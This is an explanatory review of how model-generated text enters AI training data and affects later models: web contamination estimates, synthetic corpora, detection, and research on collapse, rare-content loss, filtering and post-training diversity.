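Before training on a raw snapshot, developers usually extract the main text, drop pages that are very short or repetitive, remove duplicates and add material from other sources, such as books, code and licensed archives. The method used by He and Govindan gives a rough idea of how much this filtering removes, because it includes a quality filter from Dolma, an open training corpus. Of 50 million pages, 32 percent had at least 200 tokens of English text, 27 percent also passed the quality filter, and 21 percent remained after they removed pages that mostly repeated others from the same site.

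Filters of this kind target broken text, which competent models rarely write. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the filters behind the public corpus FineWeb kept only 3 percent of archived pages from tools that trap crawlers in machine-generated nonsense. Fluent model text is more likely to pass, and filtering may raise its share of the data. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of long pages contain model text, compared with 15 percent of short ones, so a rule that drops short pages removes proportionally more human writing.

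Including older snapshots lowers the share. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses a pool of Common Crawl pages from before 2023 and assumes that it contains little model text. A developer who took half of a training set from snapshots like these and half from August 2026 would start with model text in about 12 percent of pages, instead of the 24 percent they would get from August 2026 alone.

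Developers mostly keep secret how they mix old and new text. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, compared the public descriptions of several model families. OpenAI listed Common Crawl, Wikipedia and book collections among the sources for GPT-3 but disclosed nothing about the data for GPT-4. Meta named its datasets for the first Llama model, but for the fourth it mentioned only public data, licensed data and information from its own products. Vu and colleagues found no specific lists of datasets in papers published after 2023 and suggest copyright lawsuits may be the reason.

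Where records exist, developers reused earlier data and added newly scraped text. Vu and colleagues conclude that the "subsample" scenario, in which each model learns from a limited selection of everything gathered so far, comes closest to real practice. Developers' datasets also overlap heavily, so competing companies' models learn from many of the same pages, including each other's output.

These facts support the accumulation argument's premise that human text stays in the training data. Even in the newest snapshot, about three-quarters of pages show no model involvement, which is far from the "replace" scenario. But the synthetic share is no longer tiny. In the regression analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues, the minimum error a model can reach grows with the square of the synthetic share. That minimum error would therefore be 144 times as high at a 12 percent share as at 1 percent, if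 scraped model text were as consistently wrong as the synthetic examples in their theory.

### Synthetic data made on purpose

The web measurements leave out the synthetic text that developers generate themselves, which may be the larger source. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that pretraining on equal amounts of web text and synthetic text based on web documents improved overall performance. If the web half of such a mixture came from the August 2026 snapshot, models would have written or edited roughly 62 percent of the whole, assuming the share of text matches the share of pages. According to *It's All Training*, many recent major models rely on some form of rephrased text.

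With deliberate synthetic data, unlike scraped model output, the developer knows which text is synthetic, which model produced it and what input that model was given. *It's All Training* presents an extreme example of this approach, SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, about 80 percent of it in English.

SYNTH rests on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. About 50,000 come from a list of "vital" articles that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. The developers added 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly about cooking, and 130 other documents. They then generated the corpus in two steps:

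- A version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters wrote questions about each passage. The developers had fine-tuned it because a single large model with rotating instructions kept producing similar questions. They also varied the type of question, its difficulty, its style, its language and the imagined user.
- A second model wrote an answer and a chain of reasoning from the question, the original passage and a related passage. It had learned to do this from examples by a more advanced model.

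Each passage went through this process 100 times. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer, so that the trained model wouldn't learn to answer everything confidently. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, creative writing and editing.

The developers trained several small models on SYNTH with no separate post-training. These models trailed Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model with about 600 million parameters, by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones, despite training on far fewer tokens. A fairer comparison used the same 600-million-parameter design with different data. The SYNTH version beat versions trained on Wikipedia and on educational documents by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones, even though those two had some post-training.

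A fully synthetic training set therefore doesn't have to produce a poor model, at least in one pass and at this size. But people still contributed a lot, because they wrote the source articles, and the models that expanded those articles had learned from human text. The SYNTH models also did much worse on tests where broad web knowledge helps, which the developers attribute to the limited set of sources.

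That weakness is a loss of rare content caused by selection rather than chance. An article is on the "vital" list because many people consider its subject important, so a regional word such as "spelk" is unlikely to appear in the sources. Generating more text from the same articles would not bring it back. The developers could add an article about a missing subject, but only after somebody notices that it is missing.

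### Recognizing model text

To limit accidental synthetic data, developers first have to find it. Detectors that judge one document at a time work in two main ways. Some, such as Pangram, are classifiers trained on examples of human and model text. Binoculars, which needs no such training, compares how unpredictable a text is to one language model with how unpredictable the predictions of a second, closely related model are to the first. Text that is unusually predictable by this standard probably came from a model.

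Predictable human text causes false alarms. A detection method by He and Govindan flagged a site that hosts the Bible, probably because the Bible appears so often in training data that language models can predict it easily. Even a low error rate matters when most text is human. If models wrote 5 percent of sites and a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, about one flagged site in six would be human, even if the detector caught every model-written site.

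Those mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. On snapshots from before 2022, the open Pangram detector flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages but 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language. Visokay and colleagues think that page templates, not the writing itself, may trigger many of its false alarms. A developer who removed every flagged page would still lose more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages, including some of the minority content that the cleaning was supposed to protect.

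Better detectors exist but are expensive. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages He and Govindan tested it on, including pages from the new Wix sites that Binoculars had missed. They estimate that checking 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, test a whole collection of text at once, which averages out mistakes about single documents. They calculate three statistics: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequencies of words and phrases fall off toward the rare end, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. In synthetic text, they expect less variety, a thinner tail and less disagreement. They combine the statistics into one score,

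s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where f holds the three values for the collection, μ holds their averages in known human text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. The score is high when a collection differs from human text by more than ordinary variation would explain.

In small tests on English text, the score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, including text from families of models that Myakala and colleagues had held back. But any unusual collection can look contaminated. Legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, and with a simple threshold the test raised four times as many false alarms as intended. More careful calibration brought the false alarm rate close to the target.

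The team could not show that removing suspected synthetic text helps, because the contaminated data had not measurably reduced the accuracy of the model they fine-tuned. Removing more text than was synthetic risked harm.

Watermarks avoid guesswork by putting a hidden signal into text when a model generates it, as Google did with its translations. They only help if the model's developer adds one and nobody removes it. Many countries have passed laws that rely on watermarks or on detecting generated text afterwards. Dolezal and colleagues, who cite the EU's AI Act as an example, think such laws may be inadequate because watermarks are easy to circumvent. Rules about marking new text can't label the unmarked text already online. Dolezal and colleagues suggest certifying human work instead, with cryptographic records of where it came from. But almost no older text has such a record, so a developer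 who required one would discard most of what people have written.

The most dependable sign of human authorship is an archived copy from before 2022. Visokay's team ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 pages from that period, and it flagged only two. The copy itself must date from then, because an old web address can carry new text. He and Govindan used Bing searches to find sites that were mostly model-written, and 68 percent of these already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. Some were abandoned sites that new owners had filled with model text, while others had switched from human writers to models. The site of a former nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

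Old archives contain nothing about later events, new words or recently described diseases, and they can't grow. In less widely used languages, even an archive from before ChatGPT may contain a good deal of model output. He and Govindan cite research showing that much of the web in those languages is machine-translated.

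## Whether human data and filtering protect rare content

Keeping all earlier data limits a model's average error, but rare items can still disappear. Adding human data in every generation or filtering synthetic data before training on it can preserve rare items, but only under stricter conditions than those needed to limit average error.

### What one outside data point can do

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, showed that a single outside data point in each generation can prevent collapse. *Physical Review Letters* published the work in May 2026. It concerns exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution. In such a family, the probability of an item s is

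f(s) = exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …) / Z,

where each φ is a measurable feature of the item, each θ is a parameter that sets how much the feature counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. In an exponential family, the fitted model matches its training data on the average of each feature. Like word counts under resampling, these averages drift by chance until the data no longer vary. Jangjoo and colleagues simulated this with 20 units that could each point up or down. The models that learned only from their own samples ended up with every unit pointing the same way.

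The outcome can change if each generation also gets m items from the real distribution q. When the number of synthetic items is large, the parameters can settle into a stable distribution, proportional to

exp(−2m × D(q‖θ)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model is from q. The number of synthetic items doesn't appear in the formula. More synthetic data weakens the pull of the real items, but it also makes the random movements smaller, and the two effects cancel. For the up-or-down units, m = 1 is enough to prevent collapse, as long as every generation's training set includes an outside item.

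Even when the distribution of a model's parameters is stable, the model can be far from reality at any given moment. In Jangjoo and colleagues' Poisson example, the model's estimate of the true average count ϑ₀ settles into a Gamma distribution with shape parameter 2mϑ₀. The table shows the result for a symptom mentioned an average of 0.01 times per medical record, assuming far more synthetic records than real ones.

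| New real records per generation | Standard deviation of the model's rate, relative to the true rate | Chance that the model's rate is below a tenth of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 707% | 89% |
| 10 | 224% | 50% |
| 100 | 71% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 22% | almost none |

The long-run average rate is correct in every row. But with one real record per generation, the symptom is almost absent most of the time and far too common for occasional stretches. Holding its rate to within about 10 percent takes 5,000 real records per generation. By the same formula, doing this for "spelk", which occurs once in ten million words, would take about 500 million new human-written words per generation. A developer who trains on trillions of English words could supply that many, but it may be impossible for a language with little new writing.

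So the result is about preventing complete collapse, and the rarer the content, the more real examples are needed to preserve it. King's College London announced that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but in the preprint, Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. The university also reports evidence of similar behavior in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. In Foffano's article *Lost in Retraining*, published by the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, Marsili presents the work as a starting point for studying realistic neural networks, which differ from the models in the proof.

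Developers can also build prior assumptions into the fitting procedure, for example by penalizing extreme parameter values. This prevented collapse for the up-or-down units without outside data. In the Poisson case, the prior that Jangjoo and colleagues tried did not stop the estimated rate from falling to zero. A general prior contains no information about which rare symptoms or words exist, so it can't restore a particular one.

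Keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied maximum likelihood estimation when developers gradually add synthetic data to the original dataset. Under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. But they also constructed cases that violate some of these assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even with the original data still in the training set.

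### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

The formulas above assume a simple model that copies averages exactly, but a neural network may reproduce a rare group badly even when its training set contains enough examples. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) presents a way to measure this and to forecast whether a rare group will survive several generations.

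In their experiments, each model learned from 128 examples. A fixed number were new real examples, and the previous model generated the rest. The researchers called the most typical members of the rare group the "core". They counted a series of models as a failure if, after six rounds of retraining, the core's share of the output was less than half its share of the real data.

The forecast combines two kinds of information. Probability theory gives the chance that the next training set will contain any particular number of rare examples, once the previous model's output is known. To find out how a model responds to each number, the researchers trained many separate models for a single generation and measured their output. The forecast risk of failure is then

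μ × P₀ × P₁ × … × P₅ × h,

where μ holds the probabilities of the starting counts, each P is a table of the chances of moving from one count to another, and h holds the chance of failure at each final count. The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full series of models that tested them.

The first tests used ten kinds of generator on simple two-dimensional data. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of them, and by 16.4 points for the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion sampler DDIM. Its unusual outputs accumulated from round to round, which tests of a single generation could not show.

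The forecasts also worked on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images in which the researchers made T-shirts common and bags rare. They tried 16 combinations, with bags making up 1.25 to 12.5 percent of the real images and new real images making up 12.5 to 59 percent of each training set. The average forecast error was 3.35 points, close to the 2.77 points that chance variation in the test runs would produce alone. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the risk of losing more than half of the typical bags was above 20 percent, so adding new real images in every round didn't reliably protect the bags.

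The researchers then raised the share of bags to 20 percent and varied the amount of real data. In some runs, they also added random noise to the codes that the generator decoded into synthetic images.

| New real images out of 128 | Noise added | Runs that lost more than half of the typical bags |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42% |
| 72 | No | 9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35% |
| 112 | Yes | 8% |

More real data helped, but the amount needed depended on what happened to the synthetic images before the next model trained on them. How noise was spread across the examples mattered, as well as its total amount. In a two-dimensional test with a diffusion model, adding moderate noise to every synthetic example caused failure in 26 percent of runs. Adding twice as much noise to a quarter of the examples, which gives the same total variance, caused failure in 52 percent.

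Counting all the bags would not have revealed the loss of typical ones. With 72 real images and added noise, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds, which was about the right share. But typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their real share, compared with 82 percent without noise. The noise had made many typical bags less typical and turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier took for bags. A developer who checks only how often a minority group appears in a model's output could miss the same kind of loss.

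The small training sets make these failure rates a poor guide to large models. When bags are 1.25 percent of the data, a set of 128 images contains 1.6 of them on average, and a fifth of the first training sets would contain none. A set of a million images with the same proportions would contain about 12,500. The results are most relevant to things that occur only a few times in a training set, whatever its size. The forecasting method also needs too many training runs to be practical for large language models. On the images, it reached an error of about 4 points with 5,694 runs. Estimating the risk from full series of models was less accurate, with an error of 6.4 points after 18,816 runs.

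### How filtering works, and when an imperfect filter is enough

Filtering adds a selection step to the loop. A model generates more candidates than the developer needs, a person or program called a verifier scores each one, and the next model trains on the highest-scoring ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites Feng and colleagues (2025) as an example. They scored generated text by how closely it matched reference text and kept the best matches.

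A verifier can make many mistakes and still keep errors under control. Suppose that each model reproduces its training data but garbles 10 percent of the correct examples. Without a filter, errors would build up until almost everything was wrong. A verifier that passes 90 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones would hold the share of wrong training examples at about 3 percent. If it passed 60 percent of the wrong ones, the share would settle at about 22 percent. In general, if a verifier passes correct outputs at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, and each model garbles a share ε of the correct examples, errors stop short of taking over when

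b/a < 1 − ε.

A verifier can keep training data mostly correct and still lose rare content. Suppose it passes 90 percent of correct common examples but only 80 percent of correct rare ones, perhaps because the rare ones look odd. The ratio of rare to common examples would fall by a ninth in each generation, and after ten generations it would be about 31 percent of its original value, even though the training data could still be 97 percent correct. To preserve rare content, a verifier has to pass correct rare and common examples at the same rate, or new human data has to make up the difference. Detectors of synthetic text can also treat some kinds of human writing unequally. The open Pangram detector flagged far more human-written bilingual pages than English-only ones.

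Human choice is also a filter. Suppose that people see two outputs at a time and keep the one they like better, and that when one is in a common style and the other in a rare style, they choose the common one 60 percent of the time. If the rare style makes up a share y of the outputs, its share of the chosen ones is

y² + 2y(1 − y) × 0.4 = 0.8y + 0.2y².

When y is small, it falls by about 20 percent per generation. A style that started at 1 percent would fall to about 0.11 percent after ten generations, even though people chose it in 40 percent of direct comparisons. If half of each training set were new human data, the style's share of the training data would settle at about 83 percent of its original level, similar to how the share of "he" settled in the biography example.

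Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that models trained repeatedly on their own curated output come to optimize the preferences of the people who curate it. Qiao and colleagues point out that variety vanishes in the process and biases can grow. Optimizing for curators' preferences is useful when people agree on what is better, such as a legible image rather than a blurred one. When tastes or needs differ, the model moves toward whatever the curators prefer most often. Curators can also favor rare content, as the sampling method STAR does by filling quotas for each group, but they have to know which groups to look for.

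### Filters that have seen only part of the data

Qiao and colleagues examined what happens when the verifier's reference data are incomplete. Their main examples are hospitals and banks, which have limited real data and can't pool it for privacy reasons. A hospital that treats few children might compare synthetic patient records with its own. An accurate record of a childhood disease would look as unfamiliar as a badly generated one, so the verifier would tend to reject both. The next model would produce fewer such records, and the verifier would reject most of those as well.

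For bell curves, Qiao and colleagues proved that selection can undo the protection that accumulation provides. They assumed that the verifier always keeps the fixed share of candidates closest to a target, and that the process starts near enough to that target. Even when the original data and all earlier batches stay in the pool, its average then moves to the target and its variance shrinks to zero. After t batches, the variance falls at least about as fast as

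t^−ψ,

where ψ is a positive number that depends on how strict the selection is.

For selection around the pool's own average, ψ is 1 minus the share of the pool's variance that each selected batch keeps. If each batch keeps 80 percent of the variance, as in the earlier example of sampling bias, ψ is 0.2 and the decline is slow. Selecting only the quarter of a bell curve nearest its center leaves each batch with only about 3 percent of the variance. The pool would then be down to about 10 percent of its original variance after ten batches and about 1 percent after 100. Without selection, a pool built from batches of 100 samples would keep about 98 percent indefinitely.

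The image experiments used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles; STL-10, which has similar subjects; and CelebA, which has faces. Qiao's team trained a diffusion model on real images, then divided real images unevenly among ten parties as reference sets. In each round, the model generated four times as many images as needed, and a selection method chose a quarter of them to add to a growing pool. The team then trained the next model on a fixed-size sample of that pool. When the reference set for CIFAR-10 contained only airplanes, the other nine classes quickly became rarer.

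The table shows recall, the measure of variety, after ten rounds with uneven reference sets. The last two rows are the team's proposed remedies.

| How the images were selected | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the centers of clusters of generated images | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the center of the local real images | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
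| Best match to the variation in the local real images | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Best match to a shared reference | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Scores based on every party's data | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The evidence that local references cause harm is inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, selecting by local images gave less variety than random selection, but filtering helped when the reference sets were evenly mixed. On faces, uneven reference sets still gave much better results than random selection. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the regular structure of faces, since a set of mostly one type of face still shows what faces look like in general. On STL-10, local selection slightly increased variety but made the Fréchet inception distance worse. The team also left the original training images out of the pool, which made the experiment a harsh test.

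Both remedies use the Wasserstein distance to compare collections of images, and both let the parties combine their knowledge without sharing raw images. In one, the parties repeatedly exchange intermediate data that lie partway between their own images and a common reference, until the reference approximates the average of all their collections. The filter then drops the synthetic images whose removal would bring the rest closer to that average. In the other, each image receives a separate score based on each party's data. As images are selected, further high scores from the same party count for less and less, so the selected set has to suit all the parties.

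Separate scores gave the most variety on all three collections. One possible reason is that a Wasserstein average can blur distinct groups. The average of two tight clusters lies halfway between them, where there may be no real data. Neither version can protect content missing from every party's data. Qiao and colleagues also warn that if most parties share a bias, the filter could impose it on everyone.

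### When filtering removes variables

Developers also filter the variables that a model may use. In a study with thousands of genes and few patients, a researcher might first rank the genes by how strongly each is associated with the outcome, then train a model on only the top few dozen. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied what happens when the outcomes used for this ranking come from an earlier model. They use "screening collapse" to mean that these model-generated outcomes make the ranking drop variables that real outcomes would have kept.

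Zhang and Chen ran an experiment on a public dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 genes. A model supplied the labels for each new generation, and three different ranking methods chose the genes. All three methods moved away from the genes they would have chosen using real labels. Zhang and Chen then trained a final model on the chosen genes using real labels, and its predictions still got worse over the generations. Human data added at the last stage can't restore a gene that the ranking has already removed.

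In their theory, the original information can fade quickly. In the simplest case, the variables are unrelated to one another, no noise is added to the generated labels, and each generation has r examples of p variables, with r smaller than p. The average signal from each relevant variable is then multiplied by r/p in each generation. With 400 examples and 4,000 variables, a thousandth of it would remain after three generations.

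In the long run, the ranking is no better than choosing at random. If three of 4,000 variables matter and the researcher keeps 40, the chance of keeping all three is about one in a million. A variable that matters only for a small group of patients has a weak association with the outcome across the whole dataset, so it would probably be among the first to be dropped.

Real labels can slow or prevent this. If a fixed share α of the labels used for ranking is real, the average gap between relevant and irrelevant variables settles at α times its original size instead of vanishing. But a smaller gap is harder to detect. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a gap one-tenth as large takes roughly 100 times as many observations to detect equally clearly.

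Accumulating data adds observations, which can prevent screening collapse if the relevant variables still rank highest in the combined data. If correlations between variables have already reversed the ranking, more observations make the wrong ranking more certain.

### Training on the output of several models

If one model has lost a rare item, another trained on different data may still produce it. Using theory and experiments on language models, Vu and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of real data and each other's output can learn from one another's private data, but also risk becoming more alike. Training repeatedly on the same material tends to do harm, while new material can help even when it is synthetic.

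Both effects appear in a simple example. Suppose that developer A's human data contain the word "spelk" and developer B's do not. Each developer builds every new training set from three sources: half from its own human data, a quarter from A's latest model and a quarter from B's. If a and b are the word's frequencies in the two models, and h is its frequency in A's human data, they settle where

a = h/2 + (a + b)/4 and b = (a + b)/4.

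Ignoring chance losses, the solution is a = 0.75h and b = 0.25h. Model B now produces a word it would otherwise lack, while model A produces that word a quarter less often than it appears in model A's human data. The models differ half as much as they would if each had trained only on its own human data.

Without human data, the benefit would be short-lived. If both developers trained only on an equal mixture of the two models' outputs, each model would, on average, use the word at half its original frequency after one round. From then on, both models would depend on the same pool of text. If the word disappeared from that pool by chance, neither model could restore it.

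Developers can gain more coverage this way when their data differ more. Major developers' datasets overlap heavily, so their models have fewer rare items to pass to one another. A hospital or regional archive with records that nobody else holds could contribute more if its model reproduces the rare items and other developers' filters keep them.

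## Whether uniform outputs come from recursive training

Chatbots tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, such as for a joke or a metaphor, and chatbots from competing companies often give the same answers. Recursive training and post-training could each cause this. Most of the evidence suggests that post-training is the larger cause, but developers now do much of their post-training on other models' output, so the two causes overlap.

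### Measuring variety

The simplest measures count words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. "The river runs and the river bends" has seven words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 71 percent. Five of its six two-word sequences are different, so its distinct-2 score is 83 percent. Longer texts contain more repetition, so researchers cut texts to the same length before comparing them.

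Word counts don't detect paraphrases. "Time is a river" and "The years flow past like water" have no words in common but express nearly the same idea. To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They calculate the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical texts. Semantic diversity is usually 1 minus the average similarity. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7 and the diversity is 0.3.

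Another approach is to ask the same question many times and count the different answers. Suppose a chatbot names a US state 100 times and picks California 80 times, Texas 10 times and Florida 10 times. It has given three different answers, but one of them dominates. The effective number of answers takes this into account. It is

exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is each answer's share, and here it comes to about 1.9. It would be 3 if the three states were equally common.

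### Variety over six generations

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed evidence that recursive training narrows language. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger version of the model in the *Nature* experiment, on three tasks: summarizing news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories from short prompts. The first model learned from human text. The next five followed the "replace" scenario, each starting from the same pretrained model.

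The table shows three of their measures. Distinct-3 measures the variety of three-word sequences. For sentence structure, they diagrammed the grammatical relations in each sentence and measured how much the diagrams differed. All scores are percentages, and higher means more varied.

| Task | Measure | Human text | Model 1 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Distinct-3 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
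| | Sentence structure | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Distinct-3 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Sentence structure | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Distinct-3 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Much of the loss occurred before any recursive training. Model 1 had learned the tasks only from human text, yet its output already showed more than four-fifths of the total fall in distinct-3 for stories, about three-fifths for abstracts and two-fifths for summaries. The sampling settings probably contributed, since the team used top-p sampling and temperatures of 0.3 for summaries, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.7 for stories.

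Guo and colleagues write that variety fell fastest over the generations for stories, the most creative task. Their figures support this only for sentence structure, and by a narrow margin. Between the first and last models, distinct-3, which measures the variety of three-word sequences, fell by 13 percent for stories, 28 percent for summaries and 39 percent for abstracts. The stories were generated at a higher temperature, which may have slowed the decline.

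The stable scores for meaning measure variety across texts written for different prompts. Summaries of different news articles will differ in meaning even if the model always summarizes a given article the same way, so the scores don't show whether a user who repeats a question would get a different answer.

For stories, adding human text that no earlier model had seen, about a fifth of each training set, reduced the decline only slightly. Discarding the 20 percent of synthetic stories that a grammar checker rated lowest made the decline worse, probably because such filters favor ordinary sentences.

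Later work on recursion has mostly measured error rather than variety. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, trained small OPT and GPT-2 models over ten rounds and measured perplexity. Several models trained on their pooled output performed better on this measure in the long run than one model alone. The direct evidence on variety therefore comes mainly from small, old models without preference tuning, and is a weak basis for explaining how a current chatbot behaves.

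### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can isolate the effect of post-training. Both had the same pretraining, so any model-generated text scraped from the web has affected both.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made this comparison for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks, from arithmetic to creative writing. Post-training had three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and earns rewards for good ones. The table shows how each stage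 changed the semantic diversity of two versions, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Stage | Reasoning version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

Almost all of the reasoning version's loss of diversity came from imitating about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This is distillation, so the post-training stage that caused the largest loss was also a round of training on synthetic data. The instruction version started from the fine-tuned reasoning version, then learned from the answers of a wider range of models, and recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. A broader set of teacher models may therefore help, although retraining an already narrowed model could have had some effect of its own.

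Karouzos and colleagues did not include a version fine-tuned on human-written answers, so their results can't separate the effect of training on model-written answers from the effect of training on any narrow set of examples.

Six other versions skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average but were less reliable. On a test of grade-school math, their first answer was right 50 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the reasoning version and 80 percent for the instruction version.

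Some of the narrowing is just the removal of mistakes. When the team counted only correct answers, less than 10 percent of the loss of variety remained on one programming test, but 83 percent remained on a test of following instructions. For stories, which have no correct answer, the effective number of different outputs fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A model acting as judge still preferred the tuned versions' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

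The outputs became less varied in meaning but more varied in wording. On the story task, the reasoning version's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Guo's team found nearly the reverse, but Karouzos's team compared repeated answers to one prompt, whereas Guo's compared texts across prompts. The contrast may therefore come from the measurements, in which case it would not help tell the two causes apart.

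Other researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each drew answers that all had essentially the same meaning. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than the data it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and dataset. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating a user's turn from the assistant's also made answers more alike, even at high temperatures.

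### Whether a model can stand in for many people

Varied answers don't necessarily reflect varied ideas. If everyone in a group wavers between red and orange when asked for the color of "anger", their answers differ but they share one idea. If half the group always picks red and the other half always picks black, they have different ideas. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, call the second kind of variation conceptual diversity, and they tested whether preference tuning reduces it.

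The researchers compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. Only one model in each pair had been tuned on preferences. Most of the other models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison mainly isolates the effect of preference tuning. Each model simulated 150 people, each of whom named a color for 199 words, twice per word. To vary these people, the researchers raised the temperature or added text to the prompt, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job. Their score rises as the differences between people grow relative to the differences between each person's own two answers.

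Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. Preference tuning lowered the models' scores by a further 0.5 points on average, which is small compared with the human score. In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. Among real people, the estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing was 43 percent for animals and 69 percent for politicians. Tuning lowered this probability by about 8 percentage points in the models. Unlike people, the models did not disagree more about politicians than about animals. In one pair of models, based on Google's Gemma, the tuned version was at least as diverse as the other in some conditions.

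In four of the five pairs, the tuned model had learned from preferences that other models supplied. In the fifth, it had learned from human preferences, but the untuned model gave too many invalid answers for Murthy and colleagues to use the pair. They therefore couldn't test whether human feedback alone has the same effect.

### How preference tuning concentrates probability

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate answers. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical response, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability, more helpful. Some of this preference may be justified, because the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer.

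Feedback from models can have the same bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research in which model judges preferred text they found easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

Preference tuning turns a mild bias of this kind into a strong one. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y. Suppose that the reward for y is its true quality q(y) plus a bonus for typicality, α log π₀(y). Developers train the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β). The typicality bonus contributes a factor of π₀(y)^(α/β), so the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to

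π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β).

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative shares. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 50 percent of its answers, a thief in 30 percent and a healer in 20 percent. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 66, 24 and 11 percent. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5 and the shares become 92, 7 and 1 percent. This is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/2 or 1/5, but the change is built into the model and remains when the user leaves the temperature at 1. Preference tuning can therefore produce in one generation a shift about as large as the one that took ten generations in the example of "he" and "she".

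Small differences in quality have a similar effect. With a β of 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e², or about 7.4. A model can therefore converge on one answer even if raters have no bias toward typical text.

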